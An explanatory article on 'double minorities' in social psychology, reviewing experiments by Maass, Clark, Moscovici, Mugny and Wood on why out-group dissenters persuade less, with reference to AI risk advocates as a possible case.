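# Double minorities: dissenters whose views and identities both differ from their audience's

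## What a double minority is

In social psychology, a double minority is a person or group that differs from an audience in two ways: few people in the audience share its view, and the audience sees it as belonging to another group. In studies that began with a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Anne Maass and Russell Clark found double minorities less persuasive than single minorities, which differ from the audience only in their view. *Social categorization in minority influence* (Clark and Maass, 1988) reported the same pattern in arguments about gay rights. The finding matters to anyone who brings an unpopular warning to people outside their own group, including AI risk advocates, who argue publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Many of these advocates come from two small communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists, to which most of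 their listeners do not belong.

Suppose most nurses on a hospital ward oppose a move to twelve-hour shifts. A nurse on the ward who speaks up for the longer shifts is a single minority. An accountant from the hospital's finance office who makes the same case to the nurses is a double minority. The labels depend on the audience. In the finance office, where everybody likes the longer shifts because they save money, the accountant is in the majority, and the nurse would be an outsider who shares the majority's opinion.

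"Minority" refers here primarily to opinion. Experimenters typically use the word for a source that is few in number and argues against the prevailing norm, according to *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996). Many definitions add that the source has no special competence or status, which excludes experts and political leaders with unusual views. A dissenting expert is therefore an awkward case, with a minority view but some of the authority that experimenters deliberately withhold from minority sources.

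An in-group is a group that the audience member counts as their own, and an out-group is any other group. Even a trivial difference can create the division. Mugny and Pérez (1991), in *The social psychology of minority influence*, describe earlier experiments in which people favoured their own group after experimenters had sorted them only by a supposed preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky.

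Other researchers use "double minority" for a person who belongs to two disadvantaged groups, regardless of what the person thinks or who is listening. In *Interactive Effects of Obvious and Ambiguous Social Categories on Perceptions of Leadership*, the double minorities are gay Black men, whom participants judged to be better leaders than men who were only gay or only Black. In Maass and Clark's sense, a gay Black man who repeats a common opinion is not a minority, and a rich white man can be a double minority if he expresses an unwelcome opinion to a group that sees him as an outsider.

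### Measuring a minority's influence

Whether researchers find that a dissenter had any influence depends a good deal on how they measure it. Mugny and Pérez think the classic persuasion studies missed minority influence partly because they did not separate direct from indirect change. Researchers now draw three distinctions.

Public influence is change that people show when others will learn their answer, and private influence is change that they show when nobody will. In one of a series of British experiments that Mugny and Pérez describe, the psychologist Robin Martin asked pupils aged fourteen and fifteen how large a grant should go to students who stay on at school past sixteen. A few weeks later the pupils read a text in favour of nearly twice the sum they had named, a position supposedly backed by less than 10% of the population. For some the text came from their own school, and for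 others it came from a rival school with a bad reputation, which made it the work of a double minority. Some pupils expected to discuss their new answer with members of their group, while the rest put it in a ballot box. Across this experiment and two others, which divided the pupils by sex or at random, an in-group text generally changed public answers more than an out-group text did.

Direct influence changes listeners' views on the point the source argued, while indirect influence changes their views on related points the source did not mention. Wood and colleagues give the example of a speaker who argues that corporations bear most of the responsibility for pollution. Asking listeners whether they agree measures direct influence. Asking them whether individuals are mainly responsible measures indirect influence, because a listener who now rejects that idea has moved towards the speaker,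 perhaps without noticing.

The last distinction is between immediate and delayed change. People may change their views more once they have stopped thinking about the source, so some researchers ask again after days or weeks. The handbook chapter *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes a study in which a minority's unusual definition of drugs changed people's underlying ideas about drugs, and the change was still present ten days later. The same definition from a majority had no significant effect of that kind.

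A show of hands after a debate is a public, direct and immediate measure. An anonymous opinion poll is private, but it is still direct if respondents say whether they accept the advocates' claim.

### Conversion theory and the evidence for it

The best-known reason to expect a gap between these measures comes from the French psychologist Serge Moscovici. His conversion theory of 1980 holds that every disagreement creates a conflict, which people settle differently depending on who disagrees with them. When it is a majority, they compare their answer with everyone else's and try to reduce the difference. They give way in public without thinking much about the issue or changing their private judgment. When it is a minority, they assume it is wrong and avoid siding with it because that would make them deviants too. But if the minority keeps repeating its position and refuses to compromise, some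 of them begin to wonder what it has seen and check its claim against the facts. This checking, which Moscovici called validation, can lead to conversion, a change in what people privately believe while they still reject the minority's position in public.

His early evidence came from a 1969 experiment in which two confederates sat among four real participants and called blue slides green. When the pair always said "green", the participants said it 8.42% of the time, compared with 0.25% in a control group. When the pair said "green" on only two thirds of the trials, the figure was 1.25%. In a later test on colours between blue and green, participants who had sat with the consistent pair started to see green sooner than the control group did.

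That might have been a change in how people spoke rather than in what they saw, so Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, asked 46 women students about afterimages, the colours that appear on a white screen after a slide goes off. A blue slide leaves a yellow-orange afterimage and a green one leaves a reddish purple. In the two influence conditions, each participant heard a confederate call every slide green and was told that either 81.8% or 18.2% of earlier participants had also seen the slides as green. Participants who believed the confederate held the minority view reported afterimages closer to purple, most clearly after she had left the room, but those who believed she held the majority view did not.

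This result has not held up well. Butera and colleagues describe replications in which majorities produced the same drift, and others in which it appeared only, or most strongly, among participants suspicious of the experiment. A simpler explanation is that an odd answer from anyone makes people look more closely at the slide.

The evidence is much stronger for the broader claim that minorities have more hidden influence than open influence. *Minority Influence* (Wood and colleagues, 1994) pooled 97 experiments and found that minorities had more effect on private, indirect measures than on direct ones, whether private or public. Minorities that people saw as especially consistent had more influence than the rest. The 1996 paper, by the same lead author, found that people who heard a minority's message showed a small to moderate increase in agreement on the point at issue, compared with people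 who heard no message. Majorities had more influence than minorities on direct measures, public and private, but the two did not differ on indirect private measures. These results support half of Moscovici's scheme, since majorities also had hidden influence.

Direct agreement was about equally weak in public and in private, so fear of other people's disapproval cannot be the whole explanation. Wood and colleagues infer that people do not want to be on the same side as a deviant group, even when no one is watching. The type of minority also mattered. In experiments where the source was an unusual social group, such as gay students or a feminist organisation, people agreed less on direct measures than on indirect ones. Agreement was about equal on both kinds of measure when the source was only a statistic, such as the 18% of the population who hold some opinion.

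This is a hint that a dissenter's identity separately reduces agreement, particularly open agreement. An experiment that varied only identity would be stronger evidence, because studies that use a feminist group and studies that use a percentage may differ in many other ways. A group that is unusual in society is also not always an out-group for the participants.

### Two penalties, or something worse

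A cleaner test needs four kinds of source, since a source can hold a majority or a minority view and belong to the in-group or the out-group. The figures below are invented and show the average shift towards the source, in points on an attitude scale, among listeners who did not already agree with it. "Majority view" means the view that most of the audience's group holds.

| | In-group source | Out-group source |
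|---|---|---|
| Majority view | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Minority view | 0.6 (single minority) | 0.3 if the two penalties simply add up (double minority) |

Dissent reduces an in-group source's influence by 0.4 points here, and being an outsider reduces the influence of a source with the majority view by 0.3. If these losses are separate, both apply to the out-group dissenter, and the expected shift is 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.3. A smaller shift indicates compounding, which means that the joint loss of influence is larger than the sum of the two separate losses. If the out-group dissenter achieves only 0.1, for example, the joint loss is 0.9 instead of 0.7, and the extra 0.2 is the compounding. Dissent then reduces the outsider's influence by 0.6 points, compared with 0.4 for the insider. A shift above 0.3 would suggest that the audience minds outsider status less in a dissenter than in a source with the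 majority view.

An experiment that compares only in-group dissenters with out-group dissenters can't establish compounding, because it covers only the bottom row. It can show that 0.3 is less than 0.6, but 0.3 is what two independent penalties would produce. To detect compounding, the experimenter also needs the top row, especially the outsider with the popular view.

The predicted influence also depends on whether the penalties are subtracted or multiplied. If each penalty removes a proportion of the influence instead of a fixed number of points, dissent leaves 60% of it and outsider status leaves 70%, so the out-group dissenter should achieve a shift of 0.42. An observed shift of 0.35 would then be below the proportional prediction but above the additive one, which is 0.30. This report defines compounding additively, and a small departure from the additive prediction should not carry much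 weight.

Real shifts in opinion can also be away from the source. *Studies in Self-Categorization and Minority Conversion* (David and Turner, 1996) reports two experiments with majority and minority sources from both the in-group and the out-group. Participants moved away from both majority and minority out-group sources, towards a more extreme version of their own group's position, and the shift did not fade on delayed or private measures. Only in-group sources produced the pattern that Moscovici described, and even there the differences tended to be relative. These results do not fill in the table, however, because as Butera and colleagues describe the studies, the in-group's message fitted what participants already thought and the out-group's message contradicted it. Part of the apparent disadvantage of being an outsider is therefore disagreement with the message.

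### Three communities and two questions

Rationalists are the community that grew up around LessWrong, an internet forum founded in 2009, and its writing on reasoning and AI. Many were discussing the dangers of very capable AI years before newspapers covered the subject. They share a lot of jargon, which can identify a speaker as one of them within a few sentences.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to choose where help does the most good. Some effective altruists work on global poverty or farm animal welfare, while others fund and staff work on AI risk. Belonging to the movement therefore does not make someone an AI risk advocate.

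ML researchers do and publish technical research in machine learning, at universities or companies. Their work makes them a group, and they hold no common position on AI risk.

One person can be all three. A doctoral student might publish at the main machine learning conferences, post on LessWrong and give a tenth of her income to charities that effective altruists recommend.

Whether AI risk advocates are a double minority therefore depends on the audience. They are one if most of the audience disagrees with their view and also sees them as outsiders. Counting opinions can settle the first condition, but the second depends on perception, which can change. In a 1999 follow-up experiment, summarised by Butera and colleagues, David and Turner gave participants a message from an extreme faction of feminists, the participants' own side. Participants were likely to see the faction as an out-group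 when the setting drew attention to divisions among feminists, and as part of the in-group when it drew attention to the divide between feminists and others. The delayed influence typical of minorities appeared mainly in the second setting.

The two answers also affect each other. Mugny and Pérez argue that a group which openly breaks with the prevailing norm looks almost at once like an out-group, or at best like the fringe of the in-group. If they are right, an ML researcher who warns her colleagues about extinction may start as a single minority and gradually become a double one as she talks. Her introduction could also matter, because a chair who presents her as a prominent effective altruist gives the audience a different idea of who is speaking than one who presents her as a colleague from a nearby lab.

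## How suspected self-interest weakens an outsider's argument

Listeners who learn which group a speaker belongs to may think they also know why she is speaking. When the accountant tells the nurses that twelve-hour shifts would be good for the ward, they can easily suppose that she is thinking of the hospital's budget. A nurse who makes the same case would have to work the shifts herself, so her colleagues have less reason to suspect her motives. Mugny and Pérez credit the psychologists Charlan Nemeth and Joel Wachtler with proposing this kind of explanation in 1973. On this account, outsider status weakens an argument indirectly, by suggesting a motive for the dissent.

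### The 1982 experiment

Maass, Clark and Haberkorn tested the idea on 120 male American undergraduates with conservative opinions. The men discussed either abortion or the death penalty in groups of six. Two members of each group were confederates who consistently argued for the liberal side. The confederates were either both men, which made them a single minority, or both women, which made them a double minority. The experiment also had a control condition.

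The men saw the female pairs as more self-interested than the male pairs, and the female pairs had less influence on them. Later authors usually mean this result when they say that double minorities are at a disadvantage, although some misremember the topic. Simply Psychology's study guide *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* cites the 1982 paper for the finding that gay advocates of gay rights persuaded a straight majority less than straight advocates did. Clark and Maass made that comparison in experiments they published six years later.

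The women could plausibly have done better than the men. Abortion affects women directly, which gives them a motive to defend it but also a reason to know more about it. Listeners who think mainly about the motive will trust a woman less than a man on the subject, while those who think mainly about the knowledge will trust her more, in which case the double minority should have the advantage. Both inferences are reasonable. Similarly, the accountant's job makes the nurses suspicious but has also shown her what the current shifts cost.

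Which inference is stronger probably depends on the question. Women have an obvious claim to know what pregnancy is like, but a conservative man may not think this knowledge settles what the law should allow. On the death penalty, neither sex has much special stake or knowledge, so neither inference gives him a reason to treat the two pairs differently.

Some later research suggests that outsiders can have an advantage when they dissent. *The effects of categorically based expectations on minority influence* reports one study that used scenarios and another that used simulated work teams, each with two in-group members and one out-group member. People responded most favourably when the dissenter was the out-group member. This held whether or not the difference between the groups was relevant to the task, which suggests that people weren't crediting the outsider with special knowledge. Perhaps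 they expect someone from another group to disagree, and find it harder to deal with a dissenter from their own.

### Discounting and augmenting

The self-interest account relies on two principles that the social psychologist Harold Kelley set out in the early 1970s. According to the discounting principle, people give less weight to one possible cause of an event when they can see another plausible cause. A speaker may argue for a claim because she has good reason to believe it or because she would benefit if others did. The more plausible the benefit seems as an explanation, the less listeners learn about the claim from her argument. Conversely, according to the augmenting principle, when people do something despite the sacrifice or risk involved, observers infer that they had an especially strong reason to do it.

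A worked example shows how much discounting could be reasonable. Suppose the claim is that longer shifts reduce mistakes, because patients pass from one nurse to another less often, and that a nurse on the ward gives this a probability of 20%. She then hears a visiting researcher, who has nothing to gain, argue that it is true. Suppose that such a researcher would argue for the claim with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. By Bayes' theorem, the nurse's new probability should be

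(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43%.

The accountant wants the longer shifts anyway. Suppose that she would argue for the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.75 if it were false. After hearing her, the nurse should reach only

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.18 / 0.78 ≈ 23%.

The nurse learns much less from hearing the argument from the accountant than from the researcher, even though the accountant is more likely to make it when the claim is true. How much the nurse learns depends on how many times more likely the speaker is to make the argument if the claim is true than if it is false. This ratio is 3 for the researcher and only 1.2 for the accountant.

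The accountant's numbers are invented, but they follow roughly from a simple model of her motives. Suppose that 70% of the time the savings alone would make her speak, whether or not the claim about mistakes is true, and that the rest of the time she would behave like the researcher. She would then argue for a true claim with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, and for a false one with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76.

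The gap grows when there are several speakers, and Maass and colleagues always used a pair of confederates. Two disinterested people who had reached their opinions independently would raise the nurse's probability from 20% to about 69%, while two people with the accountant's motives would raise it to about 26%. The gap is therefore about 43 percentage points for pairs, compared with 20 for single speakers. Real pairs usually influence each other, so this calculation overstates the gap, but a second interested speaker adds very little.

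Now suppose that the accountant would lose her job if the ward changed its shifts. She would rarely speak up for the change, perhaps with probability 0.3 if the claim about mistakes were true and 0.05 if it were false. If she did speak, the nurse's probability that the claim is true should rise to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04), or 60%, which is higher than after the researcher's argument. Although she is still an accountant and an outsider on the ward, her argument is now stronger evidence because she would probably have kept quiet unless she was convinced.

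The self-interest account predicts that the penalty for being an outsider depends on whether the opinion suits the speaker. A woman who argued against abortion in front of conservative men would be an out-group source with the majority view, and she would seem to be giving up something her own group might want. The men could trust her as much as they would trust a man, or more. Outsider status would then weaken a speaker's argument only slightly when she shared the audience's opinion but a lot when she did not, which is the pattern that defines compounding. Maass and colleagues could not observe this because every pair in their experiment argued for the liberal side.

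In the simple picture of the accountant's motives, discounting can make her argument worthless as evidence, but it cannot make the argument count against her claim. Suspicion of this kind should therefore leave listeners' views unchanged, whereas the out-group sources in David and Turner's experiments drove listeners in the opposite direction. This difference also helps to distinguish discounting from other explanations. A listener might still move away from her claim for a related reason, thinking that anyone with so much to gain would have found a better argument if there were one.

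The calculation counts only the speaker's willingness to argue as evidence, but listeners in a discussion hear more than that. If the accountant brings the ward's error records, her motives may affect which months she chose but not what the records contain. The nurses can check the figures and largely ignore why she collected them. Abortion and the death penalty are harder cases because much of the disagreement is moral, and there may be no agreed way to check the answer. Listeners may then rely more on their opinion of the speaker, though it is less clear why the speaker's motives should affect the strength of a moral argument.

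### How people discount in practice

People do not always discount one cause of an event when another is possible. In *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, Fischhoff and Shaklee (1977) ran three experiments on how information about one cause affects judgments about another. In the first, mentioning a second possible cause did not change how likely people thought it was that the first had contributed. They lowered that estimate only when they learned that the second cause had definitely influenced the event.

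Earlier studies had used different methods and produced inconsistent findings, so James Anderson compared several of these patterns in a single experiment in 1984. He measured how certain people were about their explanations. They were significantly more certain in the augmenting condition than when there was a single cause, and significantly less certain in the discounting condition. When a known cause came with another that was merely possible, they were about as certain as with one cause alone, which fits Fischhoff and Shaklee's result.

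Neither study measured persuasion, but together they suggest that a speaker's group membership is often too weak a clue to cause much discounting. A woman might benefit from legal abortion, but listeners would also have to believe that this was the reason for her opinion. The men in the 1982 experiment seem to have believed it, given how they rated the female pairs. The augmenting result is also encouraging for outsiders, because it suggests that listeners notice when someone speaks to their own disadvantage.

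The ratings are also ambiguous. The men may have suspected the women of self-interest and therefore rejected what they said, or they may have rejected it for some other reason and then called the women self-interested to explain their reaction. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by varying the speakers' apparent stake in the issue without changing their sex, for example by telling some groups that the two male confederates worked at an abortion clinic. If suspicion reduces influence, these men should lose influence too, although their listeners still see them as fellow men.

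### What the choice of issues leaves open

Comparing abortion with the death penalty does not isolate the effect of self-interest, because the topics differed in two ways that could affect a minority's influence. Women have a particular stake in abortion but not in the death penalty. Public opinion was also moving towards the liberal position on abortion but not on the death penalty, and the Zeitgeist hypothesis holds that a minority has more influence when it argues for a view towards which the wider society is already moving.

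The Zeitgeist alone would not explain why women had less influence than men on the same issue, because it would help both pairs on abortion and hinder both on the death penalty. But it could distort a comparison of the gap between men and women across the two issues. If neither pair persuaded anybody to oppose the death penalty, the women could not do worse than the men, and the gap on that issue would disappear whether or not self-interest played a part. Clark and Maass returned to the role of the Zeitgeist in their 1988 experiments.

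It would have helped to test a third issue, registration for a possible military draft, which the United States brought back in 1980 for men only. A man who argues the liberal side of that issue has an obvious stake in it that a woman lacks. The table shows which pair should influence conservative men more under the two predictions described above, and under a simpler one, that men would rather agree with men.

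| Issue | Suspected self-interest | Perceived competence | Preference for the in-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Male pair | Female pair | Male pair |
| Death penalty | No difference | No difference | Male pair |
| Draft for men only | Female pair | Male pair | Male pair |

Mugny and Pérez's account of the experiment covers only the abortion discussions. The men's greater influence there counts against the idea that competence determines influence, but it fits suspected self-interest and a preference for the in-group equally well. The death penalty groups are more informative, because a similar gap on that issue would be hard to explain by self-interest. If there was no gap, self-interest would look more plausible, but only if the male pair had enough influence on the death penalty that the women could have had noticeably less.

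Mugny and Pérez point out that men and women were not socially equal categories, so a difference between the pairs could reflect how much the men valued each sex as well as the boundary between the sexes. Conservative male students in the early 1980s might have given a woman's opinion less weight on almost any political subject, which would produce a gap on both issues even if they did not suspect her motives.

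The experiment was also smaller than it sounds. Each group of six had four real participants, so 120 men make at most 30 groups. If the experimenters spread them evenly over two issues and three conditions (male pair, female pair and control), each of the six cells had about five groups, or 20 men. The men in a group heard the same discussion and could influence one another, so their answers were not independent.

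Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. With four men per group and a guessed correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1.9, so twenty men provide about as much information as ten or eleven who never met. With so few, an experimenter would have a good chance of detecting a gap on a single issue only if it were well over one standard deviation, which is very large for an experiment on persuasion. A difference between the gaps on the two issues would have to be larger still. A null result on the death penalty would therefore be weak evidence that the men treated the two pairs alike.

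Mugny and Pérez explain that Martin, in his experiments with British pupils, preferred to divide people arbitrarily so that he could separate the effect of group membership from that of suspected self-interest. In the experiment where he divided the pupils at random, neither group had a special interest in larger grants, yet the in-group's text still had more influence on public answers. Suspicion may well have added to the women's difficulties in 1982, but an outsider can evidently lose influence without it. Mugny and Pérez report that Clark and Maass's own later work favoured social identification as the more general explanation.

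## How a lack of shared identity weakens a dissenter's argument

According to the social identification explanation, listeners resist an outsider's opinion because agreeing would put them on the outsider's side. A nurse could be sure that an accountant has no hidden motive and still reject the accountant's opinion to avoid siding with the finance office. The evidence for this explanation comes largely from two papers that Clark and Maass published in 1988.

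### The gay-rights experiments

In three experiments, Clark and Maass compared how much in-group and out-group minorities influenced opinions about gay rights. For a straight audience that opposes gay rights, a straight advocate is a single minority and a gay advocate is a double minority. In-group minorities had more influence, both when participants talked with the minority in a small group and when they read the opinions of a majority and a minority at the same time.

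Using both set-ups helps because they have different weaknesses. In a live discussion, a confederate who plays a gay advocate may argue a little differently from one who plays a straight advocate, and participants may treat the two differently from the start. With a written message, researchers can keep the wording identical and change only the description of the source. But readers then know little else about the source, and may give that description more weight than they would in conversation.

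Maass and Clark (1983), in *Internalization versus compliance*, had earlier used a similar written set-up, exposing people to a majority and a minority opinion together. People moved towards the minority in private and towards the majority in public. Minorities prompted more supporting arguments and fewer counter-arguments than majorities did, and how much people thought about the issue helped to explain their private change but not their public change. Moscovici's theory predicts this pattern.

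Clark and Maass also tested the Zeitgeist hypothesis, that a minority has more influence when the trend in society favours its view. They found no relation between participants' perception of the trend and the minority's influence. This is evidence against the idea that people consciously follow a trend. It is weaker evidence on whether trends explain differences between issues, because people who are all thinking about gay rights in the same year may not disagree much about where opinion is heading.

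The comparison of gay and straight advocates comes from these experiments. Simply Psychology wrongly attributes it to the 1982 paper on abortion and the death penalty. The 1983 paper is not the source either, since it compared minorities with majorities. Mugny and Pérez cite a 1984 paper by Maass and Clark for the definition of a double minority, and the experiments on gay rights came four years later.

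The Simply Psychology study guide gets the date wrong and also, in effect, attaches the 1982 explanation to the 1988 finding. It explains the result partly by saying that straight listeners saw gay advocates as self-interested. The men in the 1982 study did see the female pairs that way, but Clark and Maass rejected this kind of explanation for their 1988 gay-rights results.

### Social identity theory

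Clark and Maass took their results as support for social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel developed with John Turner in the 1970s. The theory starts from how people sort one another into groups. According to Mugny and Pérez, people overestimate the differences between members of different groups, especially those near the boundary, and sometimes overestimate the similarities within a group.

People who see themselves as members of a group also apply its characteristics to themselves. A nurse who thinks nurses are practical and caring will think that she is too. Her opinion of herself then depends partly on how nurses compare with other groups, such as accountants, which gives her a reason to judge nurses favourably and to keep them distinct from those groups. These motives should matter most on questions that define what a nurse is.

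Turner concluded in 1981 that an in-group source should have more influence than an out-group source. According to the self-categorization theory that he and others later developed, people infer a group's typical opinions and automatically assign them to all its members, including themselves. Wood and colleagues add that people hold opinions acquired this way with confidence because they seem obviously valid. No similar process makes an outsider's opinion feel like one's own.

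This account differs from discounting in testable ways. It predicts a gap even when neither group has anything to gain, and a larger gap when the setting draws attention to group differences. It can also explain why listeners sometimes move away from a source's position, since disagreement keeps the groups distinct.

Outsiders may lose influence because they are outsiders, or because the audience thinks badly of their group. Neither the gay-rights experiments nor the 1982 comparison of men and women can separate these explanations. Many straight people in the 1980s had a low opinion of gay people, so the participants may have resisted gay dissenters more because of that stigma than because the dissenters were outsiders.

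A dissenter's reputation can affect their influence even when no group boundary separates them from their audience. Mugny and Pérez describe a version of the blue-slide experiment in which Moscovici and Elisabeth Lage first discussed originality with the participants. About 13% of answers were then "green", compared with the usual 8% or so, as an odd answer could now look creative. The increase was small, perhaps because people also associate originality with eccentricity.

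### Self-interest or identity?

The basic comparison in the gay-rights results does not contradict Kelley's principle of discounting and augmenting, although Clark and Maass also concluded that the results did. Gay people benefit from gay rights, so discounting also predicts that gay advocates will have less influence than straight ones. Augmenting could predict the reverse, since a gay person took a risk by speaking up in front of unsympathetic strangers in the 1980s. But a straight advocate took some risk too, because listeners might have assumed that he was gay. Kelley's principle makes no clear prediction without an estimate of each effect.

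A gay speaker who opposed gay rights would be a better test. Listeners who thought mainly about his motives should find him unusually convincing, while those who thought mainly about his identity would still see him as an outsider.

In the companion paper, *The role of social categorization and perceived source credibility in minority influence*, Clark and Maass (1988) tested something close to this. They showed participants a majority and a minority position on abortion. Some out-group minorities argued for abortion and others against it. When the minority came from the in-group, participants moved towards it in private and towards the majority in public, as participants had in 1983. When an out-group minority argued for abortion, private opinions did not change, but when one argued against it, participants became more favourable to abortion.

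Self-interest does not easily explain both failures. A group that gains from legal abortion gives something up by opposing it, so listeners have a reason to distrust the group's support but not its opposition. They could have suspected a different motive in each case, such as a personal stake behind support and religious loyalty behind opposition, but the identity explanation is simpler because it needs only one reason for both results.

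The move towards abortion looks like a deliberate retreat from the out-group, but participants may simply have been following the majority, whose position they also saw and which presumably favoured abortion when the minority opposed it. A condition with only the minority's message could distinguish the two explanations. Neither explains why participants didn't move when the out-group argued for abortion, since they could then have moved against abortion, either to retreat from the minority or to follow the majority.

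Clark and Maass also measured how credible the minorities seemed. Participants found in-group minorities more credible, and those who found a minority more credible moved further towards its position. In-group minorities still had more influence when the researchers controlled for credibility, which roughly means comparing in-group and out-group minorities that participants found equally credible. This suggests that lower credibility does not fully explain why out-group minorities had less influence.

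This is the most direct evidence that suspicion is not the whole explanation, because suspicion should make a source less credible. But controlling for credibility ratings accounts for credibility only as well as the ratings measure it. Suppose that in-group minorities shift opinions by half a point more than out-group minorities, entirely because they seem more credible. If 70% of the variation in the ratings within each group reflects real differences in perceived credibility and the rest is noise, controlling for the ratings removes only 70% of the gap. The remaining 0.15 points would look like a separate effect of identity even though there was none.

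Controlling for credibility can also bias the result in the opposite direction, because people who come to agree with a speaker for some other reason may then rate her as credible. The control would then remove some of identity's real influence and make the remaining gap too small. The size of that gap therefore matters, since a large one would be hard to attribute to noisy ratings.

### Groups with nothing to gain

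Mugny and Pérez describe a stronger experiment, which removed any plausible motive by dividing people according to a criterion with no social meaning. In this study, carried out in Greece with the psychologist Stamos Papastamou, participants looked at 36 black and white figures in a six-by-six grid and chose their favourite row and column. The experimenters called this the "McHolson" test and told all the participants, whatever they had chosen, that their answers placed them in group X.

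Participants then read a text that blamed industry for pollution and argued that blaming individuals hid the real culprits. Some were told that a minority of typical group X members had written it, while others were told that the writers were typical members of group Y. Before and after reading, participants rated on seven-point scales how much they blamed industry and how much they blamed individuals such as housewives and drivers. The text influenced participants more when it was attributed to group X.

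The experimenters also varied how participants thought about the writers. Half of the participants chose five of eight personality traits, such as mental flexibility or emotional dependence, to describe the message. The other half chose five of eight social characteristics, including age, religion, profession and political attitudes. The gap between X and Y was larger for the participants who chose social characteristics, as social identity theory predicts.

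Self-interest explains little here, because a liking for certain black and white figures has no obvious connection to an interest in blaming industry. It might have played some part in the half of the experiment that involved social characteristics, since a participant who imagined that group Y members were factory workers or Communists could also imagine their motives. But Mugny and Pérez found the in-group advantage in general, not only in that half.

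Another possible explanation is that participants, who had no reason to think the test was fake, expected people who liked the same figures as they did to see pollution in the same way too. They would then have trusted group X as they might trust a film critic who shares their tastes. The experiment is good evidence that an outsider can lose influence without seeming self-interested, but weaker evidence that participants were protecting a valued identity, especially since they had acquired it only a few minutes earlier.

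In 1982 Mugny and Papastamou had participants read a minority's text on pollution and look for either one or five identities that they shared with the minority, from a list of eight. The list included sex, student status, youth, religious background and political party. The minority had more influence when participants looked for five.

The additional influence came mainly from a rigid version of the text, which created more conflict than a flexible version. It was also larger among participants whose opinions were already fairly close to the minority's. Mugny and Pérez think that a sense of common membership can counteract the feeling of exclusion that a rigid message creates. If so, bluntness is less risky for an insider than for an outsider.

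People who looked for one shared identity chose 1.68 on average. Among those who looked for five, participants with views far from the minority's chose 3.39 and those with closer views chose 4.31. The average gap between the two conditions was therefore a little over two identities instead of four. The higher number among participants with closer views also shows that people more readily see a shared identity with someone whose opinion they already find acceptable.

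The comparison did not fully separate opinion from identity, because one item on the list was ecological policy. A participant who decided that she shared the minority's ecological policy had already partly agreed with it about pollution. Looking for five similarities also takes more thought than looking for one, and could make people like the minority more. The result fits the identity explanation, but a list of purely social memberships would have tested it better.

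### Agreement with a disliked group

People may also change an opinion they already hold when they learn that a disliked group shares it. Wood and colleagues tested this in 1996 with students at Texas A&M University. About a month before the experiment, the students gave their opinions and said how important it was to differ from two groups, the Ku Klux Klan and the Radical Lesbian Feminists.

Each student then learned one group's opinion. The Klan supposedly agreed that anyone who is willing and able to work hard in the United States has a good chance of succeeding. The feminists supposedly believed that employers should not consider employees' sex when deciding on promotions. Most students already held similar views.

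Students could move away from a group by reading the statement differently. In preliminary tests, some people took "should be considered" to mean discrimination against women, while others thought it applied only to jobs that require physical strength. A student who wanted to disagree with the feminists could adopt the milder reading and then accept the statement a little more. To see whether this happened, the researchers asked half the students for their interpretation before their opinion, and the other half after.

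The table shows how far opinions moved away from the group's position, in points on the researchers' attitude scale.

| | Opinion asked first | Interpretation asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Students who strongly wanted to be different from the group | 0.07 | 1.42 |
| Students who were fairly indifferent to the group | 0.47 | 0.82 |

Students who strongly wanted to be different changed their opinions much more when the researchers first asked for their interpretation. A statistical analysis of the students who gave their interpretation first suggested that the new reading explained the change of opinion. The students found a meaning that made a different opinion reasonable, rather than simply reversing their opinions, which helps to show how identity can affect apparently reasoned judgment.

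The evidence that identity caused the movement is weaker than Wood and colleagues suggest. When the interpretation came first, the difference between 1.42 and 0.82 was not statistically significant. The indifferent students also moved, perhaps because the question introduced an interpretation they had not considered. Students moved an average of 1.41 points away from the feminists but hardly at all away from the Klan (−0.05), although one would expect many of them to want to distance themselves from it.

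The promotion question also had a built-in bias. People in the preliminary tests gave it an average rating of 2.43 on an eleven-point scale, close to the 2 attributed to the feminists. Students who started near the bottom of the scale had much more room to move up than down, so even random changes would tend to take them away from that position. A control group that heard about neither the feminists nor the Klan would have shown how much movement to expect anyway.

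### The missing comparison

Most of these experiments compare only in-group and out-group dissenters, so they cannot show compounding. Some come close to including an outsider with the majority view, but none includes all four sources that the test requires.

Both of Clark and Maass's papers compare in-group minorities with out-group minorities. In the written set-ups, participants also saw a majority position, but always alongside the minority's, so their answers reflect a choice between two sources. The Greek experiment used the same unpopular text for groups X and Y, and the experiment on shared identities also used only minority sources. All of this evidence is in the bottom row of the four-cell table.

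A 1986 experiment on taste by Willem Doise, Gachoud and Mugny is harder to classify. Men and women who preferred one-coloured patterns learned that most people of their own sex, or most people of the opposite sex, preferred multicoloured ones. They chose multicoloured patterns more often when the preference came from their own sex. Mugny and Pérez treat the source as a minority because its preference went against the participants' own. But a woman who hears that most women prefer multicoloured patterns learns that she is in the minority among women. For her, the experiment compares an in-group majority with an out-group whose taste differs from hers, so the source's group and its majority status vary together.

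The first experiment in the 1996 paper has a similar limitation. Wood and colleagues told white American students at Texas A&M that either American students, who supposedly made up 87% of the university, or foreign students disagreed with them. The American group was both the in-group and a majority, while the foreign group was neither. The experiment with the Klan and the feminists includes out-groups that share the audience's opinion, but no in-group source that makes the same statements.

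Social identity theory is compatible with at least three results for the missing comparison. If people simply prefer their own group, outsiders should lose about the same amount of influence whatever they argue, so the penalties for dissenting and for being an outsider should add up. But an outsider who also disagrees may seem even more foreign, because the difference of opinion lines up with the difference of group, and the penalties would then compound. Alternatively, dissent may make an insider look like an outsider. The insider would then lose some of the advantage of membership, and the gap between insider and outsider dissenters would shrink.

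An outsider who holds the majority view might even be more persuasive than an insider. Wood and colleagues cite earlier work by George Goethals and John Darley, who argued that agreement from people unlike oneself can increase confidence in an opinion. If an accountant agrees with nurses that short shifts are safer, the nurses have some reason to think their view is more than a prejudice of their profession. Wood and colleagues expect agreement to lower confidence when it comes from a group that listeners dislike and define themselves against.

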